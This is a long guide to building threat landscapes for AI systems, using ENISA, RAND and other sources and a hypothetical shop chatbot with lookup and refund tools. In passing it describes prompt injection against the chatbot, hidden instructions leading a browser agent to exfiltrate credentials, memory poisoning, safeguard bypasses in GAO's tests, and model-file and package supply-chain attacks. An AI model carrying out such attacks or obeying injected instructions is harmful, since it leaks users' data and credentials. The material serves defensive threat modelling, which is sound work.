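# How to define a threat landscape for AI systems

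## What a threat landscape is, and what "AI is risky" leaves out

A threat landscape is a structured account of the threats that a system, organisation or sector faces over a given period. It sets out who could credibly attack, what they want, how they would do it, and what evidence supports these judgements. The term comes from cybersecurity. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has published landscapes every year since 2013, and ENISA (2025) describes its method. Governments, companies and security vendors also produce their own. A landscape for an AI system covers the ordinary computing threats the system inherits from its servers and networks. It also covers threats that exist only because the system uses a machine-learning model, such as tampering with the data the model learns from.

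Organisations write threat landscapes to decide what to protect first. Saying that AI is risky does not help them decide, because it applies to both a hospital's diagnostic software and a spam filter, and gives no reason to pay for one safeguard before another.

### The basic terms

A hypothetical online furniture shop has a chatbot on its website. A customer types a question, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply) writes the answer. If the question is about an order, the chatbot passes the order number to a lookup tool, which fetches the record from the shop's database.

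ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) defines an asset as anything that has value to a person or organisation and therefore needs protection. The shop's assets include its customer records, the password the lookup tool uses to log in to the database, and the model itself if the shop paid to adapt it. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. The lookup tool would have a vulnerability if it fetched any order by number without checking that the order belonged to the person in the chat. A vulnerability like this can exist for years without harming anyone.

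ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, describes a threat as a combination of an asset, a threat agent, and a harmful action by that agent on that asset. A fraudster who uses the chat window to extract strangers' addresses meets this definition. The missing check is only a weakness, and the fraudster alone is only a threat agent.

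The attack surface is all the places where an attacker could get at the system. MeriTalk's *GAO Official Warns AI Expands Risk Surface, Calls for Built-In Security* quotes a list from Jennifer Franks of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. She names the model and its data, the prompts, the configuration, the interfaces and the "downstream actions", meaning whatever happens as a result of the model's output. For the shop, that means the chat window, the product pages the chatbot takes its answers from, the chatbot's settings and the lookup tool.

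Finally, risk is the likelihood of a harmful event combined with its consequences. ENISA connects most of these terms with a sentence from the risk-management standard ISO 27005: "Threats abuse vulnerabilities of assets to generate harm for the organisation". The same threat can carry very different risks. If the shop deletes each order a month after delivery, the fraudster has less to find, and the risk shrinks even though the threat is the same. People often use "threat" and "risk" interchangeably, which does little harm in conversation but can do a lot in a document that has to set priorities.

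### Two definitions from one agency

ENISA has described threat landscapes in two different ways. In its 2020 work on AI, the core of the landscape was the combination of assets, threats and threat actors. The agency and its expert group described the lifecycle of a generic AI system, from defining a business goal through training to maintenance. They sorted the system's assets into six groups (data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, artefacts), looked for ways each could fail, and catalogued 74 threats. The catalogue was deliberately general, covering no particular sector and leaving likelihood and impact to later studies of specific uses. ENISA also noted in a footnote that its list of threat actors implied no ranking.

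The 2025 methodology defines a threat landscape as information or analysis about past and current events, which should help its audience understand, in context, the threats it is likely to face. Analysts first decide on the purpose, audience and period. Then they collect incidents and ask nine questions about each one, including which assets it affected, how the attackers carried it out and what probably motivated them. According to Help Net Security's *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026), ENISA analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025 for the newest edition of its landscape. Of these, 51.3% were DDoS attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it stops responding, and 39.5% involved unauthorised access.

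The 2020 approach suits a system that nobody has attacked yet, and many AI systems are in that position. But it allows every conceivable threat onto the list and has no step for removing any. Starting from events limits the list to threats that have occurred, but it also makes the list depend on what the analysts collected. WAM's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups, ENISA warns* (2025) reported that DDoS attacks made up 77% of incidents in the previous edition, which covered July 2024 to June 2025. The two periods overlap by six months. Either the attackers changed their habits or the collection changed, and readers can't tell which from the percentages.

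Frequency is also a poor measure of importance. CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE au*, a Romanian account of the newest edition, reports that ideologically motivated incidents made up 57.3% of the total but had no significant or large-scale impact. Financially motivated incidents made up only 29.2%, but ENISA considers them the most serious threat in the short term.

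A workable definition of a threat landscape for AI systems is the set of credible threats to a stated system, organisation or sector over a stated period, with the evidence for each. The assets and actors come from the 2020 version, and the period and the attention to what has actually happened come from the 2025 version. Including only credible threats can narrow the set a great deal. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, tracked 174 threat actors over the year covered by its *Threat Landscape Report 2025*. The institutions had critical exposure to five of them.

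Landscapes also sort threats by the kind of harm. Information security traditionally has three kinds: loss of confidentiality (someone sees what they should not), loss of integrity (someone alters data or results without authority) and loss of availability (the service is not there when people need it). The five-dimension formula for AI adds failures of safety (the system injures someone) and of compliance (it breaks laws or contracts). No canonical source sets out these five. ETSI describes adversaries' goals in terms of the original three. ENISA kept those three and added three other traditional properties, such as authenticity, and seven more for AI, which include safety and data protection but have no heading for compliance. Five is therefore a convention, and four or eight would also be defensible.

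### From a warning to an entry

Many discussions start with "Our chatbot could be hacked." ENISA's 2020 landscape contains a slightly better version, in which cybercriminals might hack a chatbot to steal credit card or other data. That version includes an actor and an objective, but a full threat entry, which is one record in the landscape, has seven fields. The furniture shop might fill them in as follows, with invented details.

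| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | Fraudsters who want money, with modest technical skill and no inside access |
| Objective | Obtain many customers' names, addresses and recent orders, to send them fake delivery messages that demand a fee |
| Attack path | Open a chat as a guest; type text that the model follows as if it were an instruction (prompt injection); have the chatbot look up other people's order numbers; copy the replies; repeat with a script |
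| Asset | The customer records in the order database |
| Dimension | Confidentiality, with compliance affected as a result |
| Conditions | The lookup tool can read every order and does not check who is asking; order numbers run in sequence; a chat can contain any number of lookups |
| Evidence | In a staff test on a copy of the chatbot, 6 of 40 attempts returned a stranger's record; the shop's logs for the past year show no such attack |

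The actor field gives a rough limit on how much effort an attacker will make. These fraudsters are running a business and will go elsewhere if each address takes too long to get, but a spy or a former employee with a grudge might persist. The objective also affects how well a defense works. A cap of three lookups per chat would badly hurt fraudsters who send fake delivery messages, because they need thousands of records. It would not hinder someone trying to find where a former partner lives, who needs only one record, so that threat would be a separate entry even though the asset and most of the path are the same.

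Naming the asset helps the shop avoid worrying about stolen credit cards, a mistake that's easy to make with the general version. A payment company handles the card numbers and the shop never sees them, so that threat belongs in the payment company's landscape. Naming the dimension helps the shop identify who else has to be involved, because disclosure of personal data can bring a legal duty to notify that the engineers who run the chatbot may not know about.

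The attack path is probably the most useful field for the engineers, since they could stop the attack at any step in it. Getting a language model to ignore hostile text is difficult, but the engineers can use routine programming to restrict the lookup tool to orders that belong to the person in the chat. This blocks the attack whether or not the model follows the hostile text.

The conditions list what must be true for the attack to work, so the shop should revise the entry when one of them changes. Once a developer adds the ownership check, for example, this attack will no longer work. The evidence field records that a staff test showed the attack is possible, and that there is no sign in the logs that anyone has tried it. How much weight each kind of evidence deserves is a separate question, but a reader can see what the shop is relying on.

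### Three tests

One can judge whether a warning is specific by asking whether evidence could show it to be wrong, whether it gives a reason to choose some safeguards over others, and whether it can be ranked against another threat. Length is no guide, because a warning can run to several pages and still be generic.

No number of failed attempts can disprove the claim "our chatbot could be hacked", since the next attempt might succeed. Test results can count against the shop's entry, though. Suppose the shop switches to a newer model, changes nothing else, and repeats the test with 400 attempts and no success. A statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the true success rate, with 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of trials. Here that is 0.75%, far below the earlier 15% (6 in 40). A script that makes thousands of attempts might still get through, and real attackers may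 think of wordings that the staff did not. But the shop now has a reason to lower its estimate, and it knows by roughly how much.

The entry supports adding an ownership check and a limit on lookups. It doesn't support better backups, though they may be an excellent idea for other reasons. The general warning supports all three equally, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Summary ratings have the same weakness. TechCentral.ie's *European cyber security watchdog* reports that ENISA rated the threat level in the EU for 2025 and 2026 as "substantial". The full assessment includes more detail and recommendations. The rating alone might persuade a minister to fund cybersecurity, but it doesn't show what to spend the money on.

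Threats have to be specific to be ranked, and "the chatbot could be hacked" and "AI could be misused" are too vague to compare. A second specific entry might describe a customer who talks the chatbot into offering a €2,000 sofa for €1 and then demands that the shop honour the price. This is easier than extracting records and probably more likely, but the loss is small and staff can refuse the order. A successful theft of records could expose every customer the shop has ever had, so most people would rank it first. Someone who disagreed would have to argue about particulars, such as how many lookups a script could make before anyone noticed, which the shop could check.

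When a draft entry fails one of these tests, the problem can usually be traced to a specific field. If nothing could show that the entry is wrong, its conditions or evidence are too vague. If the entry gives no reason to choose one safeguard over another, its attack path is missing or lacks detail.

### Attacks on AI, attacks using AI, and plain failures

The phrase "AI threat" is also used for very different situations. When a fraudster manipulates the shop's chatbot, the AI system is the target. When a fraudster uses a language model to write convincing emails to the shop's accounts department, AI is the attacker's tool, and the shop could be a victim even if it had no AI. When the chatbot quotes last year's delivery charges because nobody updated its documents, there is no attacker. An attack on AI can be distinguished from an attack that uses AI by asking whether it would still work if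 the victim had no AI system. If it would, AI was only the tool.

*A double-edged bleeding edge*, from the security company Sophos, has two top-level categories, malicious use of AI and malicious targeting of AI, and separates them for practical reasons. AI mostly helps attackers produce more attacks, faster. Existing detection tools still catch many of these, because the phishing email or malicious program still has to reach its target. Attacks on AI are more about trust and supply chains (the outside software and data a system depends on), and Sophos thinks policy and secure design are usually the better answer to them. To show why the distinction matters, Sophos gives the example of a claim that AI-related incidents are "up 300%". The figure is meaningless if it combines phishing emails written by GPT with cases in which a coding agent (an AI system that writes and installs software with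 little supervision) brings a sabotaged component into a company's product.

Sophos doesn't count how often people mix up attacks that use AI with attacks on AI systems, but examples from serious institutions are easy to find. ENISA's 2020 landscape puts both under the heading of malicious use of AI, although attacks on AI systems already appear under another heading, cybersecurity for AI. Press accounts of later editions treat the growing role of AI as one trend with two sides. WAM describes AI in the 2025 edition as a tool for attackers and a new point of exposure, and CursDeGuvernare mentions both in a single sentence about the 2026 edition. These accounts don't show how much of the growth comes from each. Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape* is more specific about attackers' use of AI, reporting that ENISA saw criminals, state-linked groups and information manipulators take it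 up during 2025, often in a supporting role.

The opening summary of GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) describes two incidents, both of them attacks that use AI. In one, from June 2026, an attacker set several AI agents to work testing malicious code against security products. In the other, from February, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices with weak passwords. The idea that generative AI can itself enlarge the attack surface appears later, among the difficulties defenders face when they adopt AI tools. These incidents suit GAO's purpose, which was to study AI in attack and defence, but it would be a mistake to copy them into the shop's threat landscape as evidence about its chatbot.

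Sophos's scheme, which the company calls a work in progress, also seems to have two kinds of attack the wrong way round. It lists fake installers for popular AI tools under attacks that target AI, but the victim is a person looking for software, who need not have any AI for the attack to succeed. It lists attacks that poison or hijack a company's language-model workflow under malicious use of AI, but these could not happen without the company's model.

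Some cases can be classed both as attacks on an AI system and as attacks that use AI. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* describes covert tests in which GAO investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. For the companies that run those services, this is an attack on their system, but for the operator of an electrical grid, which featured in one test scenario, it is an attack that uses AI. Stating whose system a threat landscape covers resolves the ambiguity.

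Whether to include failures without an attacker is harder to decide. ENISA's 2020 taxonomy includes them, with classes for unintentional damage, malfunctions, outages and natural disasters alongside deliberate abuse. This has some merit, since a corrupted dataset is just as useless whether an employee ruined it by accident or out of spite. But there is a good reason to keep accidents in the organisation's general list of risks and limit the threat landscape to adversaries, which is that attackers, unlike accidents, respond to defences. A fraudster blocked by a shop's new ownership check, for example, will start looking for another way in. Past frequency is therefore a fair guide to future outages but a much weaker one to future attacks.

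Accidents can still supply evidence. If a customer mistypes an order number and the chatbot shows her a stranger's address, nobody has attacked the shop, but her mistake has revealed that one of the conditions in the entry holds.

### What the general warning is good for

An incomplete entry can still justify action. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that AI's cybersecurity capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them, and that no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating them. If this is right, evidence may be missing only because nobody has had the means to look for it. The report also expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the near term.

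The furniture shop was in this position before its staff ran their test. It had no incidents or measurements, only a feeling that a chatbot connected to a customer database might be a bad idea. That feeling justified a few days of testing and would have justified keeping better logs. It was not enough reason to scrap the chatbot or buy an expensive product to protect it, because nobody could yet say what the product had to stop.

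Sophos does something similar with the poisoning of language models, in which an attacker plants malicious data in a model's training or reference material. It has no evidence of such an attack in the wild, but it keeps the category in the classification because researchers have shown that the attack can work. An organisation that depends on outside data could do the same by noting the possibility, assigning someone to follow the research, and setting a date to review it.

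## Setting the scope: purpose, system and assets

Suppose the owner of the furniture shop is considering letting the chatbot issue refunds as well as look up orders, and asks her staff for a threat landscape before she decides. Before writing any threat entries, the staff need to know which decision the landscape is for, who will read it, what period it covers and whose system it describes.

The purpose, set by her request, is to help her decide whether to connect a refund tool and with what limits. The staff can therefore leave out threats that would be the same whatever she decides, such as a flood of traffic that takes down the whole website. Without a decision to inform, they would have no grounds for leaving out any threat.

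ENISA's 2025 methodology distinguishes three kinds of reader. Strategic readers are senior decision-makers, who want to know about developments that affect high-level plans. Tactical readers, such as system architects, want to know the methods attackers commonly use. Operational readers, such as security managers, want signs that an attack is coming. In the shop, these might be the owner, the developer who builds the refund tool, and whoever monitors the logs. One document can serve all of them if it has a summary for the owner and an annex on techniques for the developer.

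The staff need two date ranges, one for the evidence and one for the period in which the owner will rely on the conclusions. For example, they might use evidence from the past two years and rely on the conclusions for the next year. They should also record the language model's version, because old test results will lose much of their value if the supplier replaces the model after six months.

Dates also matter when comparing landscapes. ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups* gives 4,875 incidents for the year to June 2025, and the next edition gives 8,257, which is 69% more. Some of the increase may be due to a change at ENISA, which in January 2025, halfway through the earlier period, brought its landscapes into a threat analysis service with a strong focus on data collection.

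Which attacks count depends on whose system it is. CERT-EU covers the EU's institutions and their "ecosystem", while ENISA covers the whole Union, so an attack on a Spanish port might belong in ENISA's landscape but not CERT-EU's. Ownership also limits what the shop's staff can fix. They can restrict the refund tool but can't retrain the supplier's model.

### ENISA's production cycle

ENISA divides the work into six steps, adapted from the practice of intelligence agencies: direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, dissemination, and feedback.

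Direction covers the decisions above and turning a broad question into answerable ones. ENISA calls the broad question a production requirement, and its own asks which cyber threats the EU's member states face. Analysts break this into intelligence requirements, such as which strains of ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) criminals used most against EU organisations during the period. They list sources for each requirement. For ransomware, these are the sites where gangs publish stolen data and ENISA's own knowledge base and contacts.

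The question "Is it safe to let the chatbot issue refunds?" also needs to be broken into narrower ones. The staff could ask whether anyone has talked a retailer's chatbot into an unauthorised payment in the past two years, and search incident databases and the press. They could ask how many of 200 attempts to get a forbidden refund succeed on a test copy. They could also ask how much the tool can pay without a person's approval, and check its settings. Any of these answers could count for or against the refund tool, and the staff could probably have them all within a fortnight.

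In the collection step, analysts write a plan that lists the sources for each requirement, which makes gaps and overlaps easy to see. ENISA relies mostly on public material, but also uses subscription services and information from member states and private partners. Its analysts rate the sources and score each event's relevance to the EU as high, medium or low. The shop could do the same for relevance to its own business, scoring an attack on a bank's fraud detector low and an attack on another retailer's chatbot high.

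During processing, analysts make the material comparable by translating it, removing what is irrelevant or unreliable, and labeling incidents with a common scheme. ENISA (2026) reports that it made limited use of AI to support collection and processing for its newest landscape, and that experts reviewed the outputs. According to the methodology, a team that reads only English reports may miss incidents described in other languages, and relying on a single framework narrows the scope. In a landscape for AI systems, for example, an analyst whose labels all come from network intrusions may have no category for a manipulated prompt.

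During analysis, the team answers the questions from the direction step, considers alternative explanations and looks for data that don't fit. If the shop's staff find no reports of chatbot refund fraud, attackers may not have tried it, or retailers may not have disclosed it. Reviewers then check the draft. For dissemination, the team chooses a form that suits the readers. ENISA currently publishes text documents with infographics. Feedback starts the cycle again, though ENISA admits that teams sometimes don't include time to act on it in their estimates. ENISA's *How to map the cybersecurity threat landscape*, a summary of the earlier version, includes feedback in every step. That seems wise, since a developer who knows that the refund tool keeps no logs can then say so before the analysts plan to rely on them.

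ENISA's six-step cycle was designed for an agency that studies thousands of incidents. An organization that has had no incidents will benefit most from the direction step. It still needs a diagram of its system, which the six steps don't provide.

### Drawing the system

ENISA's 2020 landscape is more useful here. Its threat-modelling method is to start from the security properties the system should have, map the components and their connections, identify the assets, and only then look for threats and vulnerabilities.

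The map follows a lifecycle of twelve stages. An organisation defines a business goal; ingests, explores and pre-processes data; selects the features of the data that matter; chooses, trains and tunes a model; perhaps adapts a model trained by someone else; deploys and maintains the model; and assesses its effect on the business. The stages help because an attack can happen long before it causes harm. For example, someone who tampers with data at ingestion may cause no trouble until after deployment. The shop performs only a few of these stages itself, so the map shows its supplier as a box that the staff can't see inside.

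ENISA's six groups of assets give the staff places to look for what the shop needs to protect.

| Group | Some of ENISA's examples | What the shop might list |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Raw, training and testing data | Orders, product pages, chat histories |
| Models | Algorithms, trained models, their parameters | The supplier's model, as a service |
| Actors | Data owners, engineers, model and cloud providers, users | The developer, the model supplier, customers |
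| Processes | Data collection, labelling, model maintenance | Updating product pages, approving refunds |
| Environment and tools | Cloud services, software libraries, processors | The website's server, the lookup tool, installed packages |
| Artefacts | Access control lists, data schemas, governance policies | The chatbot's instructions, database permissions, refund rules |

People are assets too, since an attacker can deceive or bribe the person who approves refunds. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds users' safety and their trust in the system, and warns that teams often under-protect such abstract assets. Trust is hard to put on a diagram, so the shop would do better to list something it can check, such as the accuracy of the delivery dates the chatbot gives. Microsoft also recommends deciding which actions the system should never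 take. For example, the shop might decide that the refund tool should never send money to a card other than the one the customer paid with.

The staff can then trace one message through the system. The shop's software combines the customer's question with the chatbot's instructions, the earlier conversation and the relevant product page with its customer reviews, and sends everything to the supplier's model. The model returns either an answer or a request to use the lookup tool, and any record the tool fetches goes back to the model.

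*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, places a trust boundary wherever content, authority or state moves between entities with different trust assumptions or privileges. On the shop's drawing, the customer's question crosses a trust boundary when it reaches the software. So does a review, because a stranger wrote it, though fewer people would think to draw a boundary there than at the chat window. Another boundary lies between the model and the lookup tool, because strangers can influence the model's requests and only the tool has permission to fetch what is requested. Microsoft also treats prompt assembly as a security boundary, and reports that many teams find failures more likely in the gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries.

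### What agents add

The refund tool would make the chatbot more like an agent. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes an agentic system as one that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools, lasting memory and other agents, with little or no human intervention between steps. The tools, memory and other agents each add something to the drawing.

Even a simple task crosses several boundaries. In an example from *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), asking an agent to read financial documents and email a summary involves boundaries around prompts, tools, data and context (the record of the task so far). The paper traces an attack on OpenAI's Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, across all four. Instructions hidden in data entered the model's reasoning and led it to use tools to send out credentials, and the context recorded this as normal execution. Someone who lists threats to data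 and threats to tools separately could easily miss the connection between them.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) points out that tools may do more than their descriptions suggest. The refund tool's description might mention only refunds for existing orders, while the account it uses could pay any amount to anyone, so the drawing should show what the account permits.

Memory creates a boundary between one visit and the next. If the chatbot remembers customers, someone could plant a false note in March that they are entitled to refunds without returning the goods, and use it in June. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists conversation histories and long-term stores as assets, and an insider who reads them as one of the threats. It also advises that agents should never handle secrets such as passwords as ordinary text, and suggests short-lived credentials tied to a single task. An inventory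 should therefore list each credential separately, with what it allows and when it expires.

Other agents may also send messages. If a courier's agent arranges the collection of returned sofas, its messages come from outside the shop, even when they arrive through a trusted partner's account. *Agents of Chaos* lists the links between agents as boundaries, along with the link between developers and the registries they download components from.

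Researchers differ on whether to place the model inside the trusted part of the system. *When Agents Handle Secrets* places it in a hardware-protected enclosure with its local memory, its credentials and the checks on its tools, and leaves outside services beyond the boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the model as untrusted and does not assume it can resist manipulation. It draws the main boundary at the interfaces the agent uses to read files, run commands, send data or save information. The two boundaries suit different attackers. A hardware enclosure can help keep whoever runs the servers from reading the agent's memory, but it won't stop a customer from persuading the model to request a forbidden refund, which only the checks on the tools can block. Since the shop is mainly worried about customers, it should treat the model as untrusted.

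### Three owners, three lists

A language model looks very different to the company that trained it, a company that uses it through an API (an interface between programs), and a national agency. The frontier developer in the first column is a company that trains the most capable models.

| | Frontier developer | Company using an API | National agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assets | Model weights, training data and code, computing clusters | Customer records, instructions, API key, tools and their credentials | Essential services that use AI, and the suppliers they share |
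| What the model is | A product that a thief could copy | An outside service that could change or stop | A dependency common to many organisations |
| What is hard to see | What customers connect to the model | How the supplier trained and protects it | How each organisation has built its system |

Theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could be a disaster for the developer but barely affect the shop. If someone steals the shop's API key, the shop may face a large bill, while the developer has one compromised account among many. If the shop copied the developer's list, it would get many entries it could do nothing about, and its own order database would be missing.

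A national landscape can also include threats that no single organisation would notice. Help Net Security describes a case from ENISA's newest landscape in which ransomware at one Swedish IT supplier affected around 200 municipalities and regional authorities. Each could have listed the supplier as an ordinary dependency, and only someone looking at all of them together would see how much depended on it. The same could happen with a model supplier that serves hundreds of hospitals.

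### How scoping fails

In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States treat the model as one component of a larger system. They divide the landscape into learned models, specialised data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. They argue that traditional security assessments often overlook what is peculiar to AI, while most frameworks for red-teaming AI (testing it with simulated attacks) concentrate on the model. Covering the model but omitting the surrounding software and suppliers is probably the most common scoping mistake, though Smith and Ingram don't count how often each mistake occurs.

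A threat landscape that covers only models and prompts would miss attacks that involve neither. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. It had the same name as a genuine component of the test builds of PyTorch, a framework for building models. The standard installer gave priority to the public index, so it installed the malicious package instead. The package collected usernames, system settings and files from people's home directories and sent them out.

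In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The models used a file format that can run code when opened, so a team that planned to test only a model's answers could have been attacked as soon as it opened the file. More malicious models were still being found a year later. A flaw in LangChain, which connects language models to other software, let attackers run code of their choice through a component meant for arithmetic.

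Even an inventory of software versions can miss vulnerabilities. Keras, another framework, introduced a safe mode to block hidden code, but Smith and Ingram report that up-to-date copies of Keras would still load vulnerable code if the model file came from an older version.

The survey gathers examples but doesn't estimate how common these attacks are. It claims that ordinary cyberattacks on AI components are often more practical than mathematical attacks on models, but this assumes that the attacker already has access, and getting access may be the hardest part. Some examples also don't apply to every organization. One that reaches its model through an API has no model files to open, though it may well use a framework like LangChain.

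The shop can look for gaps by trying to place a published incident on the drawing. If the developer installs Python packages and the torchtriton incident has no place on the drawing, the scope is too narrow. Invoices and lists of installed packages, outgoing network connections and credentials can reveal other omissions, because people keep these records for reasons unrelated to the landscape.

An asset list has to be checked for parts of the system it omits, as well as for assets the system doesn't have. Karagjaur (2025), in *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, checked a list of seven system assets against a real model, Mistral Small 3.1, and found all but one fully represented, for a completeness score of 0.93. That is good evidence that the list describes something real, but such a score wouldn't fall if the system also contained a tool missing from the list.

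Deliberate omissions cause trouble only when readers don't know about them. ENISA's 2020 landscape concentrates on threats specific to AI and refers readers elsewhere for full treatment of cloud services, networks and sensors. It also states in a footnote that it considers the data sources secure. Anyone who copied its 74 threats without these qualifications could mistake the list for a complete one. The shop should list its own exclusions beside the drawing, with a reason for each and the name of whoever is responsible for the excluded part. If nobody can say who is responsible for the model supplier's security, for example, the owner should find out before she connects the refund tool.

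## Identifying threat actors and their goals

The shop's drawing shows where someone could interfere with the chatbot and its refund tool, but not who would want to. A threat actor is a person, group or organisation that is both able and willing to attack. A foreign intelligence service could probably trick the chatbot into issuing a refund, but it has no reason to try. A customer whose sofa arrived a month late has a motive but may not be able to do it.

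Five traits describe an actor well enough for a threat entry: motive, resources, access, knowledge and tolerance of exposure.

An actor's motive is why they attack, and their objective is what they want to happen. Two customers might share the objective of getting a refund for a sofa they have kept, one for the money and the other out of anger over a late delivery. The angry customer may keep trying long after the attempt stops making financial sense.

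Resources are people, money, time and equipment. For actors who want money, the shop can roughly calculate whether an attack is worth the resources it takes. Suppose the refund tool pays at most €50 without approval, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and each attempt takes ten minutes. Someone working by hand earns €50 for 200 minutes of work, or €15 an hour, which is a low return for a crime. A script that costs two cents per attempt brings in the same €50 for 40 cents. The staff should therefore find out whether a script could use the chat window before debating whether the cap should be €50 or €40.

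Access is what the actor can already reach, and it can make up for a lack of resources. The employee who approves refunds needs no budget to approve one for his brother. Knowledge covers methods of attack and the details of this system. A developer who leaves the shop loses her access when the shop cancels her password, but she may still remember that the account behind the refund tool can pay any amount to anyone.

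Tolerance of exposure is how much the actor minds being noticed or identified. Spies usually want to avoid both, activists often want publicity, and extortionists have to reveal a theft to be paid. INSS (2026), a publication of an Israeli security institute, notes that people running online influence operations weigh exposure differently from those engaged in espionage. They try to stay covert while working in full view, and exposure does not always hurt them. When exposure would hurt them, they can hire criminal services and deny involvement. For the shop, tolerance of exposure affects which safeguards are worth having. Requiring a login before any refund request will deter people who have given their real name and address, but not someone using a stolen account.

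### What different actors would want

ENISA's 2020 landscape lists cybercriminals, insiders, states, terrorists, hacktivists (politically motivated hackers), competitors, and "script kiddies" (unskilled people who run attack programs written by others). It doesn't include researchers or ordinary users. The list predates public chatbots like the shop's, where ordinary users may be the largest group.

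ENISA expects states to look for weaknesses in AI systems in order to gather intelligence or harm another country. A state might want a copy of a frontier developer's model, or the questions that another country's civil servants type into an AI assistant. It would have no interest in the shop unless the shop delivered to a target such as an embassy.

An actor's resources also affect what is worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examines the theft of the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are valuable because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But a stolen training method is directly useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to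 apply it. A thief without them might still sell it to someone who has them, so a threat landscape shouldn't rule out criminals just because they couldn't use what they steal.

Criminal groups can attack AI systems to make money. One of ENISA's examples is a ransomware attack on the AI systems that run a warehouse or supply chain. Criminals who target the shop might want refunds, customers' addresses, or the key to its account with the model supplier, which they could use or sell.

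ENISA added competitors to the traditional list of threat actors because some companies are increasingly willing to attack their rivals for market share. Another furniture retailer might want to know about the shop's next sale, while a rival AI developer might want the model's abilities.

Insiders are employees and contractors. ENISA also includes people who damage a dataset by accident, but the shop can cover them in its general list of risks. Malicious insiders might steal or sabotage data. Outsiders can also work through insiders, by bribing or blackmailing an employee or by getting an accomplice hired. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted gave human threats like these the highest priority. When an outsider is behind the theft, the entry should name the outsider as the actor and put the employee in the attack path. The man who refunds his brother is acting for himself,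 so the entry should name him as the actor.

Activists might break into an AI system to show that it can be done, and ENISA thought groups worried about the dangers of AI might conceivably do this for publicity. Terrorists want to cause physical harm, and ENISA gives the example of hacking driverless cars to use as weapons.

Researchers usually want to find out whether an attack works and to publish the result. A researcher who reports the result privately gives the shop a free test. But if a researcher posts a working method online, every customer who reads the post will know it too, so the shop should revise the knowledge field in its other entries.

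Ordinary users want a discount, a refund or some amusement. They have little money, skill or time to spend on an attack, and many wouldn't think of what they're doing as one. But they already have access to the system, and there are thousands of them.

### ENISA's labels and RAND's levels

Labels such as "criminals" describe attackers' motives fairly well but their abilities badly. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* focuses on ability, dividing operations to steal a model into five levels of operational capacity (OC) according to the people, time, money and access behind them. The last column below adds the actors from ENISA's list that roughly fit each level, although neither organisation makes this comparison.

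| Level | People and time | Budget | What they start with | ENISA's actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Script kiddies |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual criminals, some hacktivists |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; insiders have much less | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access | Organised criminals, terrorists, competitors, malicious insiders |
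| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people with varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | States |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | A few states |

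The budgets cover only the operation itself. Ten million dollars spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which might not even pay their salaries. An OC4 operation must therefore draw much of its strength from what the state already has.

RAND's titles for the OC levels are only illustrative, and the definitions take precedence. An intelligence agency that gives one employee a few weeks and $10,000 is therefore running an OC2 operation. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. The levels are unevenly spaced thresholds on a continuum. An attacker with $100,000 falls between OC2 and OC3, so the defender has to decide which level fits better.

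OC3 includes both insiders and ten-person gangs, although a disgruntled employee has far less money and expertise than such a gang. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who reuse the levels, explain that robust defence against either takes a similar investment. But the measures overlap only partly, so an organisation could spend all the money on keeping outsiders off its network and still be unprotected against its own staff.

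Labels are mostly enough for the refund tool. A rule that sends refunds only to the card the customer paid with will stop both a bored teenager and a criminal gang from redirecting the money, so the staff gain little by working out each one's level. Labels also help the shop decide how to respond, since it would call the police about a gang and a lawyer about a competitor.

An entry needs a capability level when the strength of a defence depends on how hard someone tries to get past it. RAND's experts rated 38 ways of getting at model weights and judged eight of them probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A frontier developer that lists only "hackers" has not decided whether to pay for protection against those eight. "Criminals" is hardly better, because it covers OC1 to OC3, and the largest budget in that range is a thousand times the smallest. A level doesn't describe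 what an attacker wants, so an entry for model theft needs a label for the motive as well as a level for the effort.

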